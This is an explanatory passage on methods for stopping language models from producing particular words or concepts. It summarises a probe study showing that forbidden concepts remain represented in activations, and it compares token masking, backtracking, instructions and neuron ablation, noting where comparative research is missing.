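A model that obeys an instruction to avoid a concept may still represent the forbidden concept in its activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) named this effect after a psychology experiment in which trying not to think of a white bear made people think of one. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes while avoiding one of 17 concepts, and trained linear probes to detect the concept in the model's activations.

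The model never named the concept when the prompt forbade it, compared with 10 percent of descriptions when the prompt neither requested nor banned it. But in the first layer, the concept's average probe score was 0.79 out of 1 when the prompt forbade it and 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention it. With the ban, the descriptions were also slightly closer in meaning to the concept, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. The effect on the probe scores was similar in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

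Much of this is unsurprising, because an instruction not to mention a white bear puts "white bear" in the prompt, and the score of 0.79 averages over the prompt's tokens. The effect persisted when the instruction only described the concept, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", but a description also tells the model what to avoid. At the last token, where the model predicts the next word, the effect was strongest in the first few layers and faded in later ones. The concept was less readable when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt asked for it, so there was no full white bear effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that their evidence is correlational. It does not show whether the remaining trace causes leaks or helps the model obey.

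### Choosing by purpose

Decoding constraints have the strongest evidence for keeping an exact string out of the output. A program can check every finished word without knowing why the model wrote it. Masking is enough for a short word whose tokens have no other use, and backtracking is better for longer words and phrases. Adding an instruction to avoid the word is useful because the model can then plan a sentence that doesn't need it, but an instruction can't guarantee that the word won't appear.

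Blocking a word family takes a longer list, or a check on stems like the one in the Taboo study. No list can cover every way of expressing an idea, so the obvious thing to try first is an instruction, which models can apply to wording that nobody anticipated. Neuron ablation may also block related wording, since one neuron often promotes several related words, but this advantage hasn't been demonstrated, and the same overlap causes side effects. In *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025), permanently zeroing neurons linked to bias gave the largest immediate reduction in bias, but it made replies shorter, vaguer and off-topic, even on neutral prompts.

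Ablation is clearly better than masks and backtracking for finding out why a model writes a word, because a mask on "coffee" would work equally well whatever had made the word likely.

No published study seems to compare neuron ablation with a token mask, backtracking or an instruction on the same words, prompts and model. Such a test would require adjusting each method to the same blocking rate before comparing the damage, because any method can appear less damaging if it blocks less.

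Two narrower comparisons are also missing. One would compare neurons with SAE features for blocking the same words, choosing both by how much they promote each word. The other would test whether adding neuron ablation to an instruction helps on prompts where the instruction alone fails. Rana's results suggest starting with late feed-forward neurons.
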